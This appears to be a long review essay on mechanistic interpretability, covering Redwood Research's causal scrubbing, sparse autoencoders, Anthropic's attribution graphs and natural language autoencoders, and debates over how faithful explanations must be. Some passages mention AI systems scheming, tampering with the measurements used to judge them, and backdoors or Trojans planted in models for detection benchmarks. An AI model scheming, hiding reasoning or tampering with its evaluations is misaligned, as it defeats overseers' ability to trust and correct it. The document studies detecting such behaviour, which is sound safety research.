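In the dialogue, the argument over induction heads centered on what would happen if someone replaced them with a few lines of code that do only textbook induction. The Redwood side guessed that the code would recover 10–20% of the loss, relative to replacing the heads' output with its average, and thought this fitted their causal scrubbing results. This is lower than the 35% figure, but that figure used a different baseline and covered only tokens where induction tends to help. Based on such numbers, the Redwood side claimed that induction heads don't exist, if the name implies that induction is most of what such a head does.

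Nanda had never thought that induction heads only do induction, and he expected many variants of it, such as matching a longer run of tokens. He was impressed that some heads look very much like induction heads while others look irrelevant to induction, and that the same pattern recurs across models. To him, induction heads showed that a network isn't the incomprehensible tangle it could have been.

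Nanda's best example of a well-explained component was an attention head in GPT-2 Small that does "copy suppression", which means that when the model is about to repeat a word from earlier in the text, the head makes that word less likely. His students had measured this on ordinary text rather than hand-picked prompts. When they restricted the head to copy suppression and similar behaviour, it kept 77% of its benefit to the model. When they also restricted its query to the information they believed it needed, the figure fell to 30–40%. He said that, as far as he knew, they had found no example of the head helping in any other way. The Redwood side answered that 30–40% isn't a complete explanation, and that the standard might have to be many nines of reliability rather than better than half.

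Explanations don't always score poorly under causal scrubbing. One researcher ran his own version of it on the published explanation of a toy network that does modular arithmetic, and the explanation held up quite well. Shlegeris's claim is about models that aren't toys. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of one, and that nobody will.

In a January 2024 review of causal scrubbing, he still considered its score the most reasonable measure of an explanation by a wide margin, yet he wished the group had never tried to produce faithful explanations. He left because he trusted the test's results. If every attempt to explain a real model is going to fail, a better way to grade explanations is of little use. He valued the method mainly because its results convinced the group to stop looking for them.

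He also thought causal scrubbing had influenced few other people. It is a nuisance to implement, it makes a researcher's explanations look bad, and Redwood had not convinced many in the field that a poor score means an explanation is wrong in an important way.

### How small models choose "is" or "was"

Greenblatt had meanwhile been working on a study, never published, of how language models with two to four layers decide whether the next word is more likely to be "is" or "was". He picked this question because the choice accounts for a relatively large part of such a model's loss, so the model is likely to use anything that helps predict it. In his view, most interpretability researchers instead choose behaviours that look simple, then divide the model up in whatever way makes some of the parts easy to understand.

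In the Redwood Research podcast, Greenblatt and Shlegeris describe how the study rewrote the model as a long sum. The first-order terms hold what each word contributes to the prediction on its own. The second-order and third-order terms hold corrections that depend on how parts of the text combine. Greenblatt then studied plots and read a great deal of web text to try to work out what each term did and which terms he could simplify or set to zero. He got furthest with specially built "polynomial" models, which are easier to break up this way. The higher-order terms took so much compute that much of the effort went into writing code for them.

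Greenblatt found that models used a very large number of small heuristics. A model would add up the evidence from single words, subtract a correction, and then correct that correction. It might attend slightly more to a capitalised word, while another term partly cancelled this effect. Greenblatt could describe some of these heuristics, but he found no easy way to write them all down, and he saw no way to reproduce the model's predictions except by training another model.

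He concluded that a successful intervention often reveals only part of how a model does something. Many other mechanisms may each contribute a little, and papers often don't report what fraction of the effect comes from the mechanism they describe.

It is hard to know how much to rely on this study. Nobody outside Redwood can check it, and Greenblatt says he has forgotten many of the details. He wasn't sure he had split up the model the right way, and a poor split could make an orderly computation look chaotic. The models were also tiny, though his impression is that larger ones are easier to understand in some ways but not in most. Still, the study started with a behaviour important to the model's performance and examined how much of it anyone could explain, which few circuit studies do.

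Shlegeris and Greenblatt suspect that the problem extends beyond one study. Biologists can talk about proteins because the parts of a protein are attached to one another, and so interact with each other far more than with anything else in the cell. Shlegeris doubts that transformers contain anything similar, since nothing in their architecture makes activations likely to form groups that interact mainly among themselves. If he is right, any description above the level of the raw arithmetic will leave a lot out. This is a conjecture, and recent work on individual neurons lends some support to a competing view.

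### A poor fit for the group

Shlegeris chose interpretability partly because he thought he was unusually good at inventing mathematical concepts and thinking up experiments. He now thinks this was a bad reason, because that talent turned out not to be what the research most needed. He wishes he had listed basic experiments that, surprisingly, nobody had run, and worked through them, starting with the simplest.

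He draws a comparison with biologists who have just built the first microscope, and who look at pond water or the grime on their feet and report whatever is interesting. He has long wanted to commission a study of two properties of a text, such as its language (English or German) and its subject (mathematics or economics). A researcher would train a probe on examples in which the two always go together (English texts on mathematics, German texts on economics), then check which property the probe had picked up on. After repeating this with a hundred pairs of properties, the researcher could see how well they had learned to predict the result. Another idea is to train a language model on a single example and look at how its answers to other questions shift. Neither experiment would produce an explanation that causal scrubbing could test, but each would let researchers answer a simple question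 by measurement.

Greenblatt puts more of the blame on inexperience. The group built methods first and tested them only a little, when it could have started with a question and looked for a method as needed. He thinks he kept working on infrastructure for too long, and that the group had poor instincts about when to give up.

He isn't certain what they should have done instead, but suggested in the podcast that "not do interpretability" was a reasonable answer. Shlegeris agreed, and thinks they should have spent the time thinking about how AI development was likely to unfold and what the safety plan should be. He thinks this would have led them to quite different projects sooner.

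None of this is evidence against strict testing itself. A team with more patience for small experiments or better research habits could have drawn other conclusions from the same year of work.

### Planning for limited time

The two also came to think that ambitious interpretability was a bad match for the planning they do best. They like to start from a concrete picture of the future, often an unpleasant one in which an AI company is moving fast and its safety staff have few resources, and ask what would help at the margin. Interpretability at its most ambitious would let a developer read a model's intentions and refuse to deploy one that was plotting, with no need for compromise. As Shlegeris says, research that aims to remove messy trade-offs gives people who are good at handling them little chance to use that skill.

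He dates his change of mind to around December 2022. Redwood was running an interpretability bootcamp, and during a week's break he wondered whether the field deserved a large effort. To find concrete uses for interpretability, the group then listed problems that nobody could solve without looking inside a model, and asked what the first research project on each should be. Very often that project didn't involve producing explanations that a human could understand.

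Their next projects seemed to confirm this. In one, they tried to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, while the model was running. They began with sophisticated methods based partly on causal scrubbing, but eventually found that simple baselines did better. When they built a benchmark for detecting whether an AI system had tampered with the measurements people use to judge it, very simple methods again worked best. Redwood Research has since focused on fairly easy safety measures that might otherwise not get done.

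These results are weaker evidence than they appear. Greenblatt points out that it is hard to show a complicated method beating a simple one without a very good benchmark, and that the models available at the time were too weak for some of the work. The simple methods may have done better partly because the problems were too crude to need anything more complicated. He also worries that Redwood has overcorrected, and that AI safety now has too few ambitious projects that differ from one another.

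This argument depends more on how soon powerful AI will arrive than on any single experiment. Greenblatt thinks mechanistic interpretability is very unlikely to solve most safety problems at its rate of progress so far, especially if powerful AI arrives as soon as many people at Anthropic expect. Someone who expects several more decades of research could accept his other claims and still reach the opposite conclusion.

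### Why an explanation might need to recover 99%

In the dialogue, the Redwood side also argued that a score such as 77% is much further from success than it sounds. They made this argument about explanations of a whole language model, using GPT-4, then the leading model, and its predecessor GPT-3.5.

1. Score an explanation by how much it preserves of the model's advantage over a crude predictor, such as one that knows only how common each word is.
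2. Most of that advantage comes from things that weak models also know, including basic grammar. Even GPT-2 Small gets most of the way to GPT-4 on a scale of this kind.
3. The difference between two strong models is therefore a thin slice at the top. By Greenblatt's rough calculation, a GPT-4 that kept less than 98% of its advantage would perform no better than GPT-3.5.
4. An explanation that recovers 90% could then consist entirely of things that much weaker models do.
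5. Scheming, or taking actions too complex for people to follow, would depend on abilities that weak models lack. The score can't show that an explanation covers those abilities until it reaches about 99%.

Suppose, for example, that the crude predictor has a loss of 7.0, the weaker model 2.1 and the stronger model 2.0. The stronger model improves on the crude predictor by 5.0, and the weaker model achieves 98% of that improvement (4.9). An explanation of the stronger model that recovers 90% of the improvement has a loss of 2.5, which is much worse than the weaker model's 2.1.

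Nanda asked whether it would help to measure the share of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 that an explanation recovers. The Redwood researchers replied that this only rescales the same number. They preferred to ask how much training a model would need to reach the explanation's loss, because this shows how hard the last few per cent are to achieve.

The argument is that when an explanation recovers 90%, no one can tell from that score alone whether it includes something distinctive about the stronger model. The Redwood side accepted that it may well do so. Greenblatt also said he should double-check the 98% figure.

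Nanda called the point compelling but doubted that a stronger model is slightly better everywhere. He thought it more likely that the stronger model gets a few crucial things right that the weaker one gets wrong, and that the differences relevant to safety are concentrated there. If so, researchers could study those cases and ignore the average.

Greenblatt had considered testing explanations on tasks where a stronger model beats a weaker one. If GPT-4 solved 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solved 20%, an explanation of GPT-4 good enough to solve 40% would clearly contain something that GPT-3.5 lacks. But he expected this to be about as hard as recovering 98% on ordinary text, because solving a programming problem takes so many abilities. The Redwood side suggested that Nanda's students find a task that small models can't do, then look for a circuit that keeps 80% of the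 large model's advantage when everything outside the circuit is resampled. They expected the attempt to fail. Nanda was a little more hopeful, though he worried that the factual knowledge such tasks need is spread over many layers. Even a success would only locate the relevant parts, and they all agreed that someone would still have to explain what those parts compute.

Nanda also replied that ablation itself damages performance. A replaced activation may carry odd information or disrupt the scale of later computations, and one head may normally cancel part of another's output. Some of the missing performance could therefore come from the ablation rather than from an undiscovered algorithm. The Redwood side saw no reason to assume this when the explanation might be wrong in an important way.

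Ahmad and colleagues later found many components that push against the main signal in the intact model, much as Nanda had supposed. This doesn't fully vindicate the explanations, because if a model relies on these components, a complete account of its behaviour should include them, and a hypothesis that leaves them out should score lower.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, took a middle position in the comments. He wrote that with existing methods, a circuit that recovers 99% has to include a large fraction of the model, and he guessed that better methods wouldn't change this because models are that messy. He remained optimistic about interpretability because he wasn't convinced that its practical benefits require 99%. Nanda has moved in a similar direction. By his July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering models and saw interpretability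 as one useful tool among many.

### Are neurons cleaner than models?

In October and November 2026, several researchers argued that neural networks are much easier to interpret than the field had believed. Their work concerns neurons, the individual hidden units of a model's MLP blocks. Researchers had long thought that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and usually blamed superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent many concepts.

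In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles". He estimated that roughly 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He thinks much of what looked like arbitrary mixing is a neuron branching out as it learns. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

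*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but these generally stood for concepts related to the fact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had also found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

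The 90% depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata says it changes with the threshold for weak activations and with choices such as whether to group similar idioms in two languages. Nanda thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely and, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. An earlier project of Cammarata's at OpenAI had judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but the blogger thezvi pointed out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7%. Cammarata now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. That is still a large change for the same network, though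 looser criteria may account for some of it.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, comes closest to the kind of measurement Redwood wanted. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and another model used each description to guess how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. Where the neuron fires strongly, replacing its real activations with the guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage from knocking it out. This is a good result for descriptions of a sentence or two. But each description covers only one neuron, and Redwood's work on induction heads showed how quickly partial explanations lose accuracy when combined.

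Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert neurons on each pass, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. By the standard of the 99% argument, that rise matters. In the invented example above, it would take the stronger model's loss from 2.0 to about 2.06, more than halfway to the weaker model's. All of the rise comes from ignoring the weak activations, before the strong ones have been replaced with an explanation.

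The result may also depend on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose, and the largest model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Explaining a single prediction by a larger model would therefore involve more neurons, however readable each one is.

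So readable neurons are compatible with what Greenblatt found. He could describe individual heuristics behind "is" and "was", but there were too many of them, and they combined in ways he couldn't explain. Nanda raised a similar worry about Cammarata's work: a neuron that recognises pointed objects could play a part in some dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks. The 2026 findings do weaken the view that a model's basic parts are unintelligible, and they give researchers better material for hypotheses. In 2023 Nanda thought superposition might be causing the mess, in which case better tools would clear it up. But if neurons were mostly clean all along, superposition can't explain much of what is missing from accounts of MLP blocks. The low-scoring explanations were mostly about attention heads, where superposition could still be a problem.

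### What the authors think now

Greenblatt and Shlegeris both still see value in studying model internals. Shlegeris believes that interpretability research is worthwhile, though not for his original reasons, and objects mainly when researchers change their goals without saying so. Greenblatt would like to see more work on how models make decisions in pursuit of goals, and thinks it could proceed without a low-level account, just as people can study how crows make decisions without understanding their neurons. He is also interested in training a decoder for models that reason in vectors instead of words. He thinks it quite plausible that mechanistic explanations are the wrong kind of description, because training doesn't tend to produce mechanisms that people find easy to understand.

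Lawrence Chan, the first author of the causal scrubbing report, no longer works on interpretability either. In February 2026 he published *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability*, which tolerates imperfect explanations more than causal scrubbing does. Researchers often define features as the basic units of the algorithm a network runs. As far as Chan knows, the only features that definitely meet this definition come from toy models trained on algorithmic tasks.

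Even there, finding the units took several attempts. Chan describes a small network that does modular addition: it adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. By checking every possible input, researchers established that its MLP block in effect multiplies certain quantities, but they couldn't say how. Chan later guessed that it uses straight-line approximations to the two squares in the identity xy = (x+y)²/4 − (x−y)²/4. Further work showed that it approximates a trigonometric integral.

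Chan used to argue that features had to be the network's real units to be useful, but he no longer thinks so. Suppose a model sorts pictures of red and blue cubes and eggs, and tracks only colour and shape. A sparse autoencoder might instead produce four features, one for each combination. The model doesn't compute with these four features, and predictions based on them may fail on unfamiliar pictures. But if the model behaves consistently within each of the four groups, a tester can check each group instead of every picture. Chan now compares such features to the way programmers divide up possible inputs when they debug software.

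## The case for exploring features in large models first

Redwood Research trusted its strict test and gave up on faithful explanations. Interpretability researchers at the AI company Anthropic instead build tools that run on the company's commercial models, look at what turns up, and use a few interventions to check the findings that interest them most. They don't score their explanations by how much of the behaviour each one preserves.

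One argument for exploring features in large models first is that the science is young. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers are still looking for the right concepts. They compare their tools to a microscope, whose value depends on what people discover with it, and point out that descriptive work came before many conceptual advances in biology. A strict test needs a precise hypothesis about some set of parts. If attention heads are the wrong parts, even a careful account of what each head does will score badly. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) add that fitting a model to a hypothesis chosen in advance is little help when nobody can anticipate how the model does something.

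The other argument is that time may be short. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei describes a race between interpretability and progress in the models. He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models, an "MRI for AI", within 5–10 years, and said that Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. On this view, even a rigorous method is of little use if it works only on two-layer models.

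Redwood's researchers also planned for powerful AI arriving soon, and for them this was a reason to stop. They and Amodei disagree about the value of partial understanding. If an explanation has to recover 99% before it covers anything dangerous, most of the benefit comes at the end. Amodei says the race isn't all-or-nothing, because every advance makes it easier to find problems. His case depends on this, because by his own estimates the full MRI would probably arrive after powerful AI. He suggests using export controls on chips to gain a year or two.

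### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation x as a weighted sum of features:

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each v has length one and gives the direction of one feature. Each f is zero or positive and gives that feature's strength on the current input. The term b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part of the activation that the other terms don't capture. The dictionary usually has far more features than the activation has numbers. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many for Pythia-70M, a small research model, and 8 times as many for Gemma-2-2B.

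Training adjusts the directions, and the small network that computes the strengths, to minimise the following quantity over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

Here x̂ is the sum without its error term. The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two.

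Suppose λ is 0.1 and the feature directions are at right angles to each other. If a feature contributes 1 to the activation, including it adds 0.1 to the penalty, while leaving it out adds 1 to the squared error, so the autoencoder includes it. If a feature contributes 0.03, including it adds 0.003 to the penalty, while leaving it out adds only 0.0009 to the squared error, so the autoencoder leaves it out. The result is a short list of active features for each activation.

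A person or another AI model then reads the texts that activate a feature and labels the feature. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. When Anthropic's researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

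Features can also serve as the parts of a circuit. Marks and colleagues looked for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the athlete that the managers like does". They set everything outside a circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained on sentences they hadn't used to find the circuit. In Pythia-70M, about 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the performance, while around 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

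These scores need careful interpretation. They leave out the first third of the circuit, and removing the residual stream's error terms, which nobody can interpret, severely disrupted the model. The circuit that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand for this kind of sentence, which they kept to 86 nodes so that they could annotate it, preserved only 21% of the performance.

### From features to an attribution graph

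A sparse autoencoder shows what an activation contains but not how the model computed it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) introduced a six-step method for tracing the computation behind a single answer. It appeared alongside the paper by Lindsey and colleagues, which applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

1. **Learn a substitute for the MLP blocks.** The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds an activation from itself, but a transcoder predicts a block's output from its input. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP block and every later one. Training again trades off reconstruction error against sparsity.
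2. **Put the substitute into the model.** The result is called the replacement model. In an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and the replacement picked the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it was harder than ordinary text.
3. **Correct the replacement for one prompt.** The researchers add back the difference between the real and predicted output of each block, and hold the attention patterns at the values they have in the original model. The output now matches exactly. This is true by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.
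4. **Draw the graph.** Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likely outputs. The weight of an arrow is the activation of the source feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. With attention held fixed, these contributions simply add up to the target's input. Error terms have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph accounts for them.
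5. **Prune it.** An algorithm removes the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output. By default this leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the arrows, and lowers the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand and draw a simplified diagram.
6. **Intervene on the original model.** The researchers suppress or amplify a group of features and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

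The first step takes a lot of compute, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate at roughly 3,800 hours on one high-end GPU for a model with nine billion parameters. But the same transcoder then works for every prompt, whereas a causal scrubbing hypothesis covers one behaviour. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) also announced a public version of the method for popular models with downloadable weights, so outsiders can use it.

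### Planning a rhyme

In the best-known result, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

Instead, the graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" fed into these features, which fed into features at the end of the line that promote the word "rabbit". The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between. They helped produce "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit.

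The interventions supported this account. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". Steering towards a different word, "green", worked only at the line break. When the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. In one poem, a second line about a peaceful night became one about "a lone white rabbit". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed the features.

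This example is a good argument for exploring first. A strict test of the improvisation hypothesis would presumably have given a low score, but nobody would have learned from that score to look at the line break. The evidence is also strong for Lindsey and colleagues' main claim that planning sometimes happens, since a few clear cases are enough to establish it. Those cases don't establish how Haiku normally writes couplets, though, and the 70% figure measures what the injected features can do rather than how much the model relies on them without intervention.

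Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs give them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they say the examples they present are the successes. Even in those cases, they think they have captured only a small fraction of what the model is doing.

### Which checks the graphs have passed

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the method more systematically. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graph predicted. They found a fairly good rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement). Errors then accumulated with each layer, and after many layers the predicted size of the effect could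 be badly wrong.

The interventions in the case studies are weaker tests than they appear. With attention held fixed, suppressing a feature is almost certain to have the predicted effect on the features it feeds directly, because the experiment uses the same weights as the graph. Only the indirect effects on later features are informative. The researchers usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. To change the output, they often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal value, when setting them to zero should have been enough. Such unnatural values are known to be able to make interventions succeed for the wrong reason.

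When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has one path for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues report both results and advise against reading much into such numbers. A strict test would have lowered the explanation's score for the second result.

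They also deliberately don't measure whether the highlighted part of a graph is sufficient to produce the behaviour, because the diagrams leave out "boring" but necessary features, such as those that recognise a maths problem. Leaving these out of a diagram is sensible, but it means the diagrams have no equivalent of recovered loss.

The other main omission is the kind of swap that causal scrubbing relies on, which should leave the model's answer unchanged if the explanation is right. In one case study, Lindsey and colleagues made a swap that should change the answer. They replaced the features for Texas with those for California, and the model named Sacramento instead of Austin as the state capital. Without swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, a label like "say a capital" can fit the chosen prompt and still miss much of what the features respond to.

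The March 2025 method can't explain some behaviours. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", the graph shows only that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" came up earlier. It can't show why the model attended to that word, because the method takes attention patterns as given. The method therefore explains almost nothing about induction, the behaviour that Redwood had scored in most detail in a language model. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) began to fill this gap four months later by explaining attention patterns through pairs of interacting features.

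Error terms cause a different problem. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the model's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost every node over the scrambled text was an error term, so they couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal. Safety researchers particularly want to understand how models handle strange inputs like this.

Researchers who explore first can still test their explanations later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible, and proposes a common framework for evaluating such claims.

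### Putting activations into words

Anthropic's next major tool was easier to read but harder to verify. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that still rebuilds an activation from a simpler description, but the description is a few short paragraphs of English.

A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description of it. The reconstructor, which has only the earlier layers, predicts the activation from the description. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one. The finished autoencoders score 0.6–0.8 on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and a perfect copy scores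 1.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To make it readable, the researchers first train both parts on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they ask to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This stage alone brings the score to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French lowers the score only slightly, so they don't seem to contain a hidden code.

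Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the carrot experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the model's activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructed activations to the model's real activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Replacing the real activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked on the older Claude 3.5 Haiku.

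The tool's most convincing success was helping to diagnose a bug. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian long before it started to answer. This led the researchers to search the training data for prompts that had been translated into English while their responses were left in the original language, and they found them. Few people would have proposed that hypothesis in advance, and the faulty data support it independently of how the autoencoder works.

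The descriptions often contain false claims about details of the text the model has just read, and the rate of such claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recur over several tokens. Deleting a true claim tends to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true.

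Those tests cover only claims that someone can check against the text. The tool was built for claims about the model's internal reasoning, which are harder to check. The verbaliser is a capable language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it could draw its own inferences and "describe structure that is not actually present". If an activation contained only the information that a poem about a carrot needs a rhyme for "grab it", the verbaliser might infer the rabbit. The experiment with the mouse doesn't rule this out, because the reconstructor supplies the new direction, which might work even if the original activation did not represent a rabbit.

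The researchers therefore treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses, which they check by other means. In one case, Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, even though a calculator tool had been rigged to return 492. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The agreement is some evidence, because the two methods can fail in different ways, but neither has been strictly tested. The length of the descriptions also limits this kind of checking. Each is about 500 tokens, so it isn't practical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

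### Features of the model or of its data?

A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild each activation from a few features, regardless of what the rest of the model does with that activation. Interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq based the main objection to the method on this point in the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*.

He imagined a model that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers work out what the user wants and summarise it in fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and length of tail. The next thirty layers draw from those numbers, without using the concept of a giraffe. With the right settings, they could draw a unicorn even if the training data had none. A sparse autoencoder trained on these later layers would still probably learn a feature for giraffes, another for elephants and, with a larger dictionary, one for fat giraffes. The giraffe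 feature would exist because many users ask for giraffes.

Bushnaq thinks the method is almost designed to produce this mistake. Good summary variables, such as size and furriness, can occur in any combination, so many of them are active at once, but the sparsity penalty favours features that are rarely active together. Lawrence Chan's example of coloured cubes and eggs has the same structure, though Chan concluded that such features can still be useful.

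The pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist replied that a language model is different because it performs a huge number of tasks, roughly one at a time. There is no benefit to representing every combination of a cartoon animal's height and a Latin verb's mood. A task's variables may be dense during that task, but they are sparse across all text because the task is rare. The dictionary's limited size also helps. With 1,000 tasks and 100,000 features, say, each task gets 100 features on average, which is enough to represent fifty variables but not a thousand kinds of animal.

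The first part of this reply is plausible, since few prompts involve both Latin and cartoons. The second part depends on the dictionary staying small, and Anthropic has been making its dictionaries larger. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the transcoder grew. This is the splitting that Bushnaq predicted, although it doesn't show which variables the model uses.

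Sam Marks, the first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, described in the same discussion a partial test of whether features only reflect patterns in the text, in which case they should also appear in an untrained network. Marks, Aaron Mueller and David Bau trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, then replaced the model's weights with random ones and trained new autoencoders. Most features of the random network had no obvious meaning and were active on more than 10% of tokens. The best ones responded to a single token, such as "man". When the researchers kept the trained embeddings, which turn each token into its first list of numbers, the best features covered a few related words, such as "make", "makes" and "making". The features of the fully trained network looked much better.

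Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test and also found the random network's features much less interpretable. But Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that in their results, the trained and random networks got similar scores when an AI model scored the features by predicting their activations from a description. This may be because single-token features are very easy to describe, and the trained network did score higher once the comparison allowed for them. Still, a high automated score is poor evidence that a feature reflects anything the model has learned.

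These experiments are evidence against the extreme view that features come from the text alone. They don't refute Bushnaq's argument, because his drawing model is a trained network. Its giraffe feature could be absent from a random network and still play no part in how the trained network draws.

Steering doesn't resolve his objection either. Adding the giraffe feature to an activation would move all fifty numbers towards their usual values for a giraffe, and the model would draw one. Similarly, injecting the "rabbit" direction shows that it affects the poem, but not that the model treats "rabbit" as a single unit.

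A swap of the kind used in causal scrubbing could reveal the difference. If the later layers used only the species, swapping the activations for "a fat giraffe" with those for "a baby giraffe" would not lower the score. In Bushnaq's model, the swap would produce giraffes of the wrong size, and the score would fall. But if every prompt named only a species, the false hypothesis would still pass.

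## The case for judging interpretability by its use in safety tasks

Bushnaq asked whether a model really computes with its giraffe feature. Other researchers would first ask whether the feature is useful. A feature that helps someone detect dangerous requests has value even if the model doesn't treat it as a unit, but it adds little if a simpler tool detects them just as well, however interpretable the feature looks.

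On this view, beating the best simple method on a task that matters is better evidence of progress than any internal score, such as the recovered loss of a circuit hypothesis or the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder. Task scores are also easier to interpret, because anyone can see why a detector that misses one dangerous request in a thousand is better than one that misses fifty.

### From an engineer's complaint to a change of plan

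Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, made this case in a series of blog posts and in a May 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. He wanted interpretability tools that find and fix bugs. He accepted that basic research can be useful indirectly, but thought it made up too much of the interpretability work in AI safety. He also thought it was hard to tell whether such research was making progress until someone applied it.

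Casper and his co-authors built a benchmark by planting Trojans, or backdoors, in image classifiers and checking whether interpretability tools could reveal the triggers the researchers had chosen. Tools that highlight the important parts of an image did poorly. Tools that generate images to provoke a particular output ranged from useless to successful almost half the time. Casper added that a highlighting tool needs an image that already contains the trigger, and an engineer who has such an image could look for the trigger without the tool.

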